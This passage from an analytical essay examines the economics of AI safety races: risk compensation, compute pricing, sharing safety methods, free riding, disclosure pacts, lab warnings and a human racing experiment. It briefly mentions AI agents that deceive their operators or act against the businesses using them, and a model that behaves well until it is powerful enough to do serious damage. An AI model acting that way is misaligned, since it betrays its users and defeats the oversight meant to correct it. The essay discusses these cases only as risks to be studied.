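| Danger per unit of performance (*k*) | Performance without a cap | Risk without a cap | Performance with a cap of 10 | Risk with a cap of 10 |
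|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.3 | 33% | 3.3 | 33% |
| 0.05 | 6.7 | 33% | 6.7 | 33% |
| 0.02 | 16.7 | 33% | 10 | 20% |
| 0.01 | 33.3 | 33% | 10 | 10% |

At *k* = 0.05 the firms choose to stop below the cap of 10, so the risk is still one third. At *k* = 0.02 they would like to reach 16.7 but have to stop at 10, and the risk falls to 0.02 × 10, or 20%. The cap limits the firms only when *k* is below 1/30, and below that point further safety research reduces the risk in proportion to *k*.

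If only firm A in the same contest has a method that lowers *k* from 0.05 to 0.02, whether sharing it reduces the total risk depends on the cap. Without a cap, sharing raises the total risk from 31% to 33% and reduces A's expected payoff from 0.46 to 0.33. With the cap, sharing lowers the total risk from 27% to 20%, but A's expected payoff still falls, from 0.46 to 0.40.

A loses by sharing even with the cap because the illustration gives a safe loss the same value as a disaster, so A has no reason to care whether its rival is safe. If a safe loss is worth *L* instead of 0, the risk without a cap becomes (1 − *L*)/(3 − *L*). The risk is 20% when a safe loss is worth half as much as a safe win. With the earlier payoffs of 10, 2 and −50, *L* is about 0.87 on this scale and the risk is about 6%. The value of *k* makes no difference in either case. In this contest, raising the value of a safe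 loss lowers the risk, but making the technology safer lowers it only near the cap.

### When better safety raises the risk

This effect can occur without competition. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a single lab that decides how capable a system to deploy after other people have done the safety work. If *C* is the capability the lab chooses and *S* is the amount of safety work, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−*C*/*S*). A catastrophe is worth 0 to the lab, and a safe system is worth *C* + *v*, where *v* is the value of going without AI.

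The lab's best choice is *C* = *S* − *v*, or no deployment if *S* is smaller than *v*. If the lab thinks life without AI is as bad as a catastrophe, *v* is zero and the chance of survival is always about 37%. If it thinks life without AI is better than a catastrophe, more safety work makes a catastrophe more likely. The table shows this for *v* = 1 when the lab can use a capability of at most 9.

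| Safety work (*S*) | Capability the lab chooses (*C*) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 39% |
| 4 | 3 | 53% |
| 10 | 9 | 59% |
| 20 | 9 | 36% |
| 90 | 9 | 10% |

With little safety work, the lab deploys nothing, so there is no danger. Some safety work makes deployment worthwhile, and the danger then rises until the lab reaches the limit. The essay compares this to aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would use them and there would be fewer crashes. Once flying was safe enough to be popular, further safety work made each flight much less likely to crash, because a pilot who ignored safety altogether could offer passengers little more than a cheaper ticket and a slightly shorter flight.

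The result depends on the survival formula, in which doubling the safety work lets the lab double its capability at the same risk. A method that protects only systems of modest capability would not have this effect. The essay therefore favours safety work on systems that developers were going to deploy anyway over work that would lead them to deploy systems they were holding back.

A lab that overestimates a safety method may take on more risk than the method removes. A lab may also do less safety work of its own because outsiders have done some for it, which economists call crowding out. Either could happen when one developer gives a safety method to another.

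The essay concludes that risk compensation should typically more than cancel the safety gain if a catastrophe would be worse than going without the technology and fear of one makes developers do far less than they otherwise would. It still predicts that compensation will usually be partial, because those conditions often fail and developers take time to respond. A commenter doubted that AI developers were holding back much at all, in which case safety work has no such drawback. The author agreed about the present but thought this might change once systems offered enormous benefits along with large risks. If so, a successful agreement on pacing would create the kind of restraint that a new safety method could undo.

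### Cheaper computing power

Computing power raises a similar problem, because a developer can spend it on either safety or performance. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy computing power and divide it between the two:

performance = *B* × (computing power for performance)^β

safety = *A* × (computing power for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

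Safety here means the odds that a developer does not cause a disaster. The exponent θ represents the safety tax. When θ is high, better systems are much harder to keep safe. A developer that doubles both kinds of spending multiplies its safety by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 1/2, this doubling cuts the odds of a safe outcome by 29% when θ is 2 and raises them by 19% when θ is 1/2.

Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, more expensive computing power makes a disaster less likely if θ is greater than α/β, and more likely if θ is smaller. In the example, α/β is 1. If a shared method lowered θ from 2 to 1/2, cheaper computing power would therefore reduce the chance of disaster instead of raising it.

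If one developer gets a big enough discount on safety, rivals can't compete, and the favoured developer can win easily while spending heavily on safety. The risk can then fall arbitrarily close to zero, unless that developer values performance for its own sake. A modest discount can instead increase the risk by provoking rivals to cut back on safety.

If better systems are much harder to keep safe, helping the developer that is better at improving performance is safer than helping the laggard, because a closer race puts both under pressure. When this difficulty (θ) is very high, helping neither is best. Even making safety cheaper for the more safety-conscious developer can backfire, because its rival may take more risks to keep up. Jensen and colleagues find that this reliably helps only if the rival believes safety is very easy and if only the winner can cause a disaster.

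These patterns come from solving the model by computer for many sets of values, and they have not been proved as theorems. Jensen's summary of the paper, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, suggests that a discount for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better than an unconditional one. Requiring an audit might also suit a safety method that saves its recipient money, since the recipient would have to show that it had not spent all the savings on performance.

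### What drivers did with safer cars

Risk compensation has a long history outside AI, and the same reasoning is behind fears that safer nuclear weapons encourage riskier postures. The best-known evidence comes from road safety. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* recounts that in the mid to late 1960s, the US government required new cars to have seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes and other safety features. The economist Sam Peltzman's *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) found signs that drivers had responded by taking more risks. In another paper that year, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), Peltzman was most confident that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". Peltzman claimed that more deaths outside cars had offset the lives saved inside them, according to Robertson's *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The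 effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977).

Later studies of the same kind of rules mostly found that drivers offset much less of the safety gain by driving more riskily. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but the direct benefits of the safety devices appeared to far outweigh it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset.

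Seat belts allow a cleaner test because a belt protects only the person wearing it. If belts made people drive more carelessly, more pedestrians and cyclists would die. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, looked for this effect in data from every American state between 1983 and 1997. People are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous, which can make belts look harmful, so they used changes in the law to isolate the effect of wearing one. Belts saved lives inside cars and had no statistically significant effect on people outside them. Some earlier evidence of riskier driving disappeared after this correction.

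Cohen and Einav also estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save about 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the federal government expected 5,536. The government may have overestimated the benefit, so the difference doesn't show that drivers offset the rest by driving less carefully. In *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (2022), Anderson, Liang and Sabia extended the data to 2019 and found that laws allowing police to stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths among people in cars by 5% to 9%. Most of their estimates showed no effect on deaths among people outside cars, although a few showed an increase.

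Airbags and antilock brakes are the main exception. Mannering, Maheshri and Winston (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, found that neither had a significant effect on collisions or injuries, and suggested that drivers had used the extra safety to make faster trips. That would be close to a complete offset, though failing to detect a benefit is weaker evidence than a precise estimate of zero. Mannering and colleagues also say that most earlier tests, including studies of speed limits and other policies, had found at least some offsetting behaviour.

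Ordinary drivers gain little by arriving before the car beside them, so they have less reason than AI developers to use added safety to go faster. Racing drivers are a closer comparison. *Notes on risk compensation* reports especially strong evidence of risk compensation in NASCAR, the American stock-car series, where driving slightly faster can greatly improve a driver's chance of winning. But racing drivers compete under rules that others enforce, and a crash does not permanently end the race for everyone.

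### If only cautious developers adopt the method

Risk compensation happens only if developers adopt a safety method. The 2026 forum post *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* argued that safety research could also raise the risk if reckless developers ignored it. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Suppose researchers show that AI systems need more tests and safeguards, but no law requires them. Cautious companies adopt them and slow down, while reckless ones carry on. Investors then move their money to the faster companies, whose better models also help them build the next ones. Eventually the leading company is more reckless than it would have been without the research.

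In an invented example, a cautious company's system has a 10% risk of disaster and a reckless company's has a 40% risk. If they are equally likely to win, the total risk is 25%. New safeguards cut the cautious company's risk to 5% but slow the company down. If its chance of winning falls below about 43%, the total risk rises above 25%. At a 30% chance of winning, the total risk is 29.5%.

In the example, a small drop in the reckless company's risk might be enough to prevent this. At that 30% chance, the total risk would be lower than before if partial adoption reduced the company's risk from 40% to below about 34%. The post acknowledges that even the worst companies may adopt some of the research, that cautious companies might attract customers and investors, and that safety checks might not slow them much. It calls its claim that caution slows development perhaps its weakest premise. But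 it questions whether the features business customers pay for, such as protection against data leaks, have much to do with catastrophic risk.

In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, Rinehart (2026) argues instead that pressure to release new models has given companies powerful incentives to build better alignment tools. This is a good answer for faults that customers notice, such as a model that ignores instructions. It is less reassuring about a model that behaves well until it is powerful enough to do serious damage.

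Another answer is to develop methods that cost so little that almost any company will use them. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* says it is reasonably likely that a few people inside AI companies could prevent an important part of the risk by implementing cheap methods. But it also says that companies may choose measures to satisfy regulators, employees or the public, so they may not adopt the most cost-effective ones.

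The forum post recommends spending more on advocacy for binding rules, and even redirecting research money to it if necessary. But rules that cover only some of the parties can cause problems. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI and specialists who adapt it for particular uses. In this model, a weak safety standard that applies only to the specialists can backfire, while suitable standards for both the company and the specialists can improve safety and performance together.

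### Postponing a failure until it is worse

A broader objection applies even if every developer adopts safety measures and nobody speeds up in response. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) describe a climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk when she is four feet above the ground. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so it would be kinder to refuse. They argue that AI safety measures could likewise make the first failure worse by postponing it until AI is more powerful. They define a failure as an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.

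The argument holds only if a failure is certain or nearly certain. Suppose an early failure would do 10 units of harm and a late one 100. A measure that only postpones the failure makes the harm ten times greater, but one that lowers the chance of any failure below 10% reduces the expected harm. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can become so reliable, because it depends on fallible people and institutions and because preventing all harm requires much finer control than causing it. They also consider the replies that people might learn from the first failure and that some measures limit the damage from a failure instead of preventing it. Methods for containing a failed system limit damage in this way, so their inventor could share them without much concern that they would only delay a failure and make it worse.

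### How much compensation sharing can survive

In the earlier payoff comparison, A gained 3.14 by sharing a method that cut B's risk from 20% to 5%, even though sharing lowered A's chance of winning by ten percentage points. If B traded a third of the added safety for speed, its risk would be 10% and A would still gain 1.58. Gan's labs traded roughly that share. A would break even if B traded about two-thirds, and would lose 1.54 if B traded all of it. If the method made B so confident that its risk rose to 25%, A would lose 3.1. These figures assume that A's chance of winning falls by the same ten points in every case, but a rival that trades more safety for speed would probably reduce that chance further.

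Risk compensation is likely to erase only part of the benefit when B is already near the limit of what it can build or is slow to respond. It could erase all of the benefit when B can still improve its system a lot and the method works equally well at every level of performance. It could increase overall risk when B overrates the method, or when having the method leads B to release a dangerous system it was holding back.

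No one can yet put reliable numbers on this for AI. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe, and how much of that reduction developers would offset by going faster is just as uncertain. That offset would matter less under a cap on performance. In the contest with two firms, lowering the cap from 10 to 5 would cut the risk from 33% to 25% at *k* = 0.05. A shared method that lowered *k* to 0.02 would then cut it to 10%, because neither firm could use the improvement to go faster.

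## Who pays for shared safety research, and what sharing reveals

A developer gets more protection from its safety research if it shares it, because the results also make its rival's system safer. But when both developers share, each can rely on the other's findings and do less research itself, which economists call free riding. Sharing can also reveal how far ahead a developer is, which may lead its rival to speed up.

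### How sharing changes the reason to do research

Suppose A has a chance *q* of winning. If it keeps its findings to itself, they protect it only when it wins, so lowering the risk is worth *q*(W − D) to A. If it shares them, they also protect it when B wins, and the value becomes:

*q*(W − D) + (1 − *q*)(L − D)

In an even race with the earlier payoffs of 10, 2 and −50, sharing raises this value from 30 to 56. Each percentage point of risk that A's research removes is therefore worth 0.30 to A if A keeps the findings private and 0.56 if A shares them.

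Receiving B's findings, by contrast, weakens A's incentive to do its own research. Suppose a system built with no safety research has a 20% risk, and each unit of research by either developer halves that risk. A's first unit then removes ten percentage points, but only five if B has already shared one unit. In an even race, sharing leads A to do more research if it expects less than about 0.9 units from B, and less research if it expects more than that.

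The table assumes that a unit of research costs 1 and that the developers divide the work evenly when they share.

| | Research by each developer | Risk of disaster | Expected payoff for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither shares | 2.06 units | 4.8% | 1.25 |
| Both share, and each decides how much research to do | 1.48 units | 2.6% | 3.08 |
| Both share, and they agree on how much to do | 1.98 units | 1.3% | 3.30 |

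When both rivals share their safety research, each does 28% less of it, but the risk still falls by almost half because each also uses the other's findings. Both would gain if each did a third more research, but neither will do so alone because it would pay the whole cost and get only half the benefit.

If A is far ahead, with a 90% chance of winning, it does about three units of research whether or not it shares, because it expects to rely on its own system. B does none in either case, because its chance of winning is too small to make research worthwhile. If A shares, B is a free rider, but A loses nothing, and the risk from B's system falls from 20% to 2.4%.

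These calculations assume that the two developers never duplicate each other's work and that neither uses the added safety to go faster. If both would otherwise have made the same discoveries, sharing also saves one of them the cost of the research.

### Why companies may share readily and spend too little

Commercial incentives give a reason to expect the pattern in the table's middle row. If one company's chatbot can't do a job, a competitor can demonstrate that its own can, and win the customer. But if an AI agent acts against the business that uses it, competitors will find it hard to prove that theirs are safer, because such failures are rare. The customer may stop trusting AI agents altogether. Companies therefore have more to gain from one another's safety than from one another's capability, and more reason to share what they know about safety. But as with other public goods, they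 may all spend too little on it.

This argument doesn't apply to all safety research. For example, customers can easily see whether a model refuses harmless requests, so a company that improves its model's judgement about refusals has a competitive reason to keep the method to itself.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) strongly suspects that exploratory safety research is undersupplied for two reasons. The first is spillovers, which are benefits to people who did not pay for the research. Economists consistently find more of them from intangible assets, such as algorithms, than from other assets. The second is that exploratory research has to be paid for in advance, whether it leads to a large business or a small one. Companies have less trouble funding small improvements to established techniques such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, and these improvements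 also make their products better.

Trout also cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted society to give safety research more or much more priority. The share choosing "much more" was smaller when the question's examples included everyday faults such as biased decisions, which suggests that the experts thought catastrophic risks were the most neglected. But the survey doesn't show that spillovers cause this neglect. Companies rushing to win customers could neglect the same research even if nobody else could use the results. Evidence from other industries is also limited. One study found that more concentrated industries invested more in pollution control, as the theory of spillovers would predict, but later work contradicted that finding.

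One remedy is to make companies pay for research together. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates cars for crashworthiness, work that no single driver would pay for. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, proposes that governments require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual insurer that the developers own. The mutual would in effect be a compulsory joint venture in safety research. It probably would not pay for research into entirely new ways of building AI, the kind most exposed to free riding, because that research would not reduce claims on its members' existing products.

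*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds a similar problem between a company that builds a language model and the competing firms that turn it into products. The builder may spend too little on safety because those firms do not pay it for the full benefit of its safety work. Competition generally leads the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits.

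#### Free riding on a rival's caution

Developers can also free ride without exchanging any findings. Emery-Xu and colleagues suppose that the chance of disaster depends partly on the losing state's precautions, perhaps because both states run dangerous tests during the race. Let γ be the winner's share of the influence on overall safety and η be enmity. If neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, and neither would have been completely safe anyway, each state's safety level is multiplied by:

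γ + (1 − γ)(1 − η)

When winner and loser matter equally, γ is 0.5. With an enmity of 0.9, each state then chooses a safety level 45% lower than if only the winner mattered. With the enmity of 0.13 that matches the earlier payoffs, the drop is about 7%. The drop is larger at high enmity because a state that hates losing places almost no value on the benefit it gets from its own precautions when its rival wins.

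Emery-Xu and colleagues draw a parallel with air pollution. Since 1985, countries have cut sulphur emissions much more than nitrogen oxides. The researchers attribute this to each country keeping more of the benefit when it cuts sulphur.

### Sharing in return for restraint

A leader that doesn't want to give its work away can ask for something in return. In *The IAEA Solution*, a 2022 draft by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, the leader shares other discoveries with a laggard that stops pursuing one dangerous technology.

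In the model, two states can each do research in every period. Research costs money, sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. Each discovery brings an immediate benefit, which is larger for a state that has it alone. At some unknown point, a discovery will turn out to be transformative AI. The first state to reach it gains a permanent advantage and the other suffers a permanent loss.

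Under the pact, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the laggard stays the same distance behind. The leader shares nothing when it reaches transformative AI. If the leader fails to share, or the laggard does research, the pact ends permanently and both are free to race.

This arrangement needs no outside enforcement because both sides benefit from keeping to it. The laggard receives a growing stock of technology without paying for research, and would lose that supply if it raced. The leader is certain to finish first as long as it shares. Both also have fewer accidents, because only the leader does research and the laggard uses only what the leader has already tested.

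#### Neither too close nor too far behind

In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a discovery is worth 0.9 per period to a state that has it alone and 0.45 to each if both have it. Research costs 1 per period and has a 40% chance of producing a discovery. One discovery in ten leads to transformative AI, which is worth 1 per period to the winner and −4 to the loser.

The pact works only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. If the laggard is one discovery behind, it prefers to race because it has a good chance of overtaking. If it is three or more behind, the leader prefers to race because it is unlikely to lose.

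The effect depends on how valuable ordinary discoveries are. If they are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up even without a pact. If they are worth a great deal, the states race whatever the gap between them. Between these extremes, the leader may share no matter how far ahead it is, if the laggard's accidents would do enough harm. This case is closest to the original argument for sharing, because the laggard can harm the leader without winning.

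Higher stakes can make the pact easier to reach. When Stafford and Trager lower the loser's penalty in the example from 4 to 1, the laggard accepts the pact at any gap, but the leader won't share at any gap because it no longer fears defeat enough.

#### Why a payment may not work

Offering the laggard money instead of technology would not prevent a race. If the leader made regular payments, the laggard's technology would stay the same while the leader's improved, and eventually the laggard would be too far behind to pose a threat. The leader would then have no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresaw this would start racing shortly before the payments were due to stop. The leader would expect that and stop paying earlier still, and by the same reasoning the agreement would collapse at the start. A single large payment would also fail, because the laggard could take the money and race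 anyway.

Sharing technology avoids this problem by keeping the laggard close enough to resume the race. This advantage is greatest when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably a long way off. In other cases, only payments work. Where both work, payments may be more stable, because the widening gap makes an unexpected event less likely to tempt the laggard back into the race.

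The same feature makes a broken pact more dangerous. If the pact collapses after many years, the laggard is still as close behind as it was at the start and has all the leader's older discoveries. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a small gap leads both sides to cut safety.

Stafford and Trager also test the pact when one side cannot monitor the other. In one version, the laggard can do secret research, but it can't openly use the results, and an accident would expose the research. In the other, the leader can hide its discoveries, so it agrees to share one at fixed intervals. This second arrangement can fail if the leader is unlucky and runs out of discoveries to share. The pact survives in some cases of each version, but neither version covers two states that can both hide their work.

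#### More than safety knowledge

The discoveries shared under this pact include technical designs, safe ways of operating them, and policies for managing their risks. A safety method alone would seldom be enough, because a laggard that has agreed not to build transformative AI has little use for a way to make such AI safe. The leader must offer something the laggard wants for other reasons, and most such things will make the laggard more capable.

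Stafford and Trager's precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted it only to stop nuclear weapons spreading. Countries without the weapons objected, and won a promise of access to civilian nuclear technology. Some studies suggest that countries receiving such help became more likely to pursue weapons, although one of these studies also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. The pact has the same basic problem, since it works only if the technology the leader shares is valuable to the laggard but does not bring the laggard much closer to the technology it gave up.

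### What a rival can infer

Sharing a safety method can reveal information about a developer's own AI systems, even if the method gives a rival no extra capability. If A publishes a way to detect AI agents that deceive their operators, B may conclude that A has built agents capable of such deception.

Economists have studied such inferences in ordinary research races. According to *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016), in an earlier model by Choi, one firm's early success can help its competitor by revealing that the problem is easier than it seemed. Firms may also announce results to show their commitment to a race, scare off cautious competitors, or prevent others from patenting the same idea. News of progress can therefore lead a rival either to work faster or to quit.

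Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose model of a race includes luck, put a number on how decisive a small lead must be before openness is more dangerous than secrecy. If *k* is a state's performance after subtracting what it gives up for safety, state *i* wins with probability:

e^(*mk*_i)/(e^(*mk*_i) + e^(*mk*_j))

The number *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. In the main example, enmity is 0.9 and capabilities range from 0 to 1.44. Knowing a rival's capability lowers the risk when *m* is below about 6 and raises it when *m* is higher. At *m* = 6, a state that outperforms its rival by 0.1 wins about 65% of the time.

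Secrecy is dangerous because a weak state doesn't know that it has almost no chance of winning, so it takes risks with safety. When luck matters more, cutting safety gains a state less, and states that know they are evenly matched become much more careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues think luck matters most early in a race, when nobody knows what will work. Revealing progress is safer at that stage than near the end.

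Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the theory with historical races. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build missiles, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that honest disclosure might have prevented this race. But the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, most of them built after it learned that it was ahead, so fear of being behind cannot be the whole explanation.

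Sputnik illustrates the danger of openness between close rivals. After the Soviet Union publicly launched the satellite in October 1957, President Eisenhower gave new priority to a delayed American programme, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret without prompting its rivals to race. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so they are weak evidence for it.

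Revealing progress can also help rivals to hold back together. As Fudenberg and Koh found, hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain.

### Warnings that speed up a rival

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The company restricted access to the model and started a programme to help defenders repair the software. Competitors also learned from the announcement that Anthropic had a model that could find such flaws. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

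*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses this episode to introduce a model of when a lab will issue a warning. Ding notes that public records can't establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans. There is better evidence that companies respond to news of progress in general. OpenAI reported that it began trying to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which is famous in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

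In the model, lab A has verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. A warning proves that the danger exists and leads defenders to act, but it contains no technical instructions or direct information about A's progress. Lab B sees the warning and decides whether to start its next research project sooner. The confirmed danger gives B a reason to be careful. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced labs, so the warning also suggests that A is ahead. B has more to gain from hurrying if A has a lead that B can still challenge.

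#### Why advanced labs stay silent

In Ding's numerical example, 70% of labs with a dangerous finding are advanced. B gains by speeding up if it thinks A is at least 60% likely to be advanced. If a regulator published every dangerous finding, B would therefore always speed up.

When warnings are voluntary, advanced labs stay silent more often than less advanced ones, because they lose 3 if B speeds up and less advanced labs lose only 1. B therefore treats a warning as weaker evidence that a lab is advanced. If B sped up after every warning, so few advanced labs would issue one that speeding up would no longer be worthwhile. So B speeds up after only some warnings, just often enough that 60% of all warnings come from advanced labs.

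Suppose a warning is worth 4 to a lab, before subtracting the cost of preparing it and any loss from B's response. B then speeds up after 61% of warnings. An advanced lab issues a warning only if preparing it costs less than about 2.2, while the limit for a less advanced lab is about 3.4. At a cost of 3, the less advanced lab would issue a warning and the advanced lab would not, even if they had identical evidence.

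#### Paying labs to warn

A regulator could try to get more warnings by rewarding labs for them. The table shows how the size of the reward affects the outcome in Ding's example.

| Outside reward for a warning | Advanced labs that warn | Other labs that warn | Chance that B speeds up after a warning | Change in accident risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4% | 5.3% | 11% | −0.020 |
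| 1.725 | 11% | 18% | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 18% | 28% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 33% | 50% | 100% | +0.077 |

(The percentages of labs are shares of those with a dangerous finding.)

A larger reward produces more warnings, but B also speeds up after more of them. The reward in the second row lowers the accident risk most, and the largest reward makes accidents more likely than if labs could not issue warnings at all. A regulator could easily miss this because the warnings would look much the same while the race sped up. Advanced labs issue exactly 60% of the warnings in the first three rows and 61% in the last.

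In the model, warnings always lower the risk of an accident when preventing the accident is the lab's only reward. Such a lab pays to prepare the warning and may fall behind B, so it warns only if the defenders' response reduces the chance of an accident by more than B's extra speed is expected to increase it.

This guarantee relies on the same assumption as the argument for sharing, that an accident caused by either lab would harm both. It can fail if the warning protects A's own customers while B's haste endangers other people. It can also fail if A gains from the publicity, so the accusation that a warning is marketing matters even when the warning is true.

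Without a reward, the benefit in the example is very small. Labs report only about 4% of dangerous findings, and the overall accident risk falls from 3.60% to 3.58%. Labs might even give no warnings at all, because B would treat any warning as proof that its sender was ahead. Ding argues that this silence would not last, since less advanced labs have the most to gain by warning.

### Three ways to share

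Ding also adds a confidential channel that lets a lab report a danger to defenders without B finding out. The channel reaches fewer defenders than a public warning, so each report prevents fewer accidents. But with the reward of 3.25 from the table's third row, adding the channel raises the total reduction in risk to 0.159 percentage points, more than six times the reduction without it.

Most of the improvement comes from a change in B's behaviour. An advanced lab now has a good alternative to a public warning, so it will keep publishing only if B rarely responds. In equilibrium, B speeds up after about 8% of public warnings, down from 61%. About a third of the advanced labs that report use the confidential channel, and the less advanced labs all publish. The share of dangerous findings that labs report rises to about 32%. These results assume that the channel never leaks.

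A confidential channel to defenders is useful when the defenders can remove the danger themselves, as with a flaw in widely used software. It doesn't help with a training method that B has to apply to its own system. That method must reach B through public release or direct transfer.

| | Who can use what A shares | What B learns about A |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | Everyone | That A has the method, and perhaps what kind of system A needed it for |
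| Confidential report to defenders | Defenders only | Nothing, unless the report leaks |
| Direct transfer to B | B only | At least as much as from public release, plus whatever A must explain to make the method work |

Public release is better when A doesn't know who its most dangerous rival will be, since it also reaches developers A has never dealt with. But A can't withdraw a published method from a rival that contributes nothing in return.

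With a direct transfer, A can make further sharing depend on what B does. If each developer could verify the other's research, A and B might agree to do the 1.98 units each that suited them both in the first table, and to end sharing if either did less. A might also insist on evidence that B was using the method to reduce risk. However, a direct transfer leaves other developers unprotected, and antitrust law may limit what two competitors can tell each other.

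Learning about A's progress may also make B more likely to win. As the payoff comparison showed, a developer that is level with its rival can tolerate a drop in its chance of winning more easily than one that is far ahead. With the same numbers and an 80% chance of winning, for example, A still benefits from sharing if that chance falls by less than about 20 percentage points. The leader therefore has the least to gain by sharing its method directly, and usually has the most progress to reveal.

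A leader can reveal less about its progress by waiting to publish a safety method until it has released the system the method was designed for. Rivals can then learn little about the leader's progress from the method that they couldn't learn from the system itself. The delay is harmless if rivals are far from building a similar system, but if they are close behind, they may build one before they have the method.

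## Experiments with people and with language models

The models described so far assume that developers compare expected payoffs, or at least copy whoever earns the most. In July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han reported an experiment in which they paid volunteers to race each other. The results did not support either of the main predictions they had registered in advance.

### A race between strangers

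In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of participants played rival companies online. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. Unsafe development also earned 2.4 points instead of 1 against a safe rival, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so nobody knew which round would be the last. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

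Unsafe development also created a risk of a setback that would wipe out everything the winner had earned in the race. A winner who had always been unsafe faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game. A winner who had been unsafe half the time faced half that risk, and a loser faced none.

The table shows what a player could expect to earn by making the same choice in every round, over an average race of nine rounds. The last column shows how often participants chose to be unsafe from the second round onwards.

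| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Both unsafe | Participants' unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 | 56% |

At a maximum risk of 10%, always being unsafe is better than always being safe, whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, the choice between these two fixed strategies is a stag hunt. At 60%, a player should choose to always be safe only if it thinks the rival is more than about 68% likely to do the same. At 90%, the threshold is about 3%.

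Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% should therefore have made safety much more attractive. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that it would lead to more safe choices, but it made no detectable difference. They had also predicted that people's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice of gambles before the race, would be related to unsafe play, but they found no such relationship.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% version after seeing how people behaved in the other two. Participants were unsafe significantly more often in this version, but differences in timing and participants weaken the comparison. The researchers ran the 60% version in June and July 2024 and started the 10% version that November. About 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. In regressions that adjust for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference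 between the versions is no longer statistically significant.

#### Reacting to the rival

The study's better-known findings come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after seeing that their predictions had failed. Of the 471 people they recruited, 340 finished the experiment. The main regressions cover 2,888 choices by 338 people.

The rival's previous move was the best predictor of unsafe play. Among players who had just been safe themselves, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just been unsafe, which would turn an even chance into about 65%. A link this strong would be very unlikely to appear by chance (p = 0.002). But the type of regression that the researchers had planned in advance, which gives each pair its own general level of unsafe play, found a weaker link (p = 0.057), so some of the apparent copying may reflect differences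 between pairs.

The evidence that falling behind makes people less safe is weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players had been safe in the previous round, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of making an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the regression leaves out the player's first-round choice. After a player's own unsafe move, the relationship disappears or reverses. People who were unsafe in the first round also tended to be unsafe later, although this link weakens once the regression includes how the race went after that round.

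Fernández Domingos and Han caution that none of these links shows cause and effect, because each choice depends on what happened earlier in the race. The regressions also leave most of the variation in people's choices unexplained.

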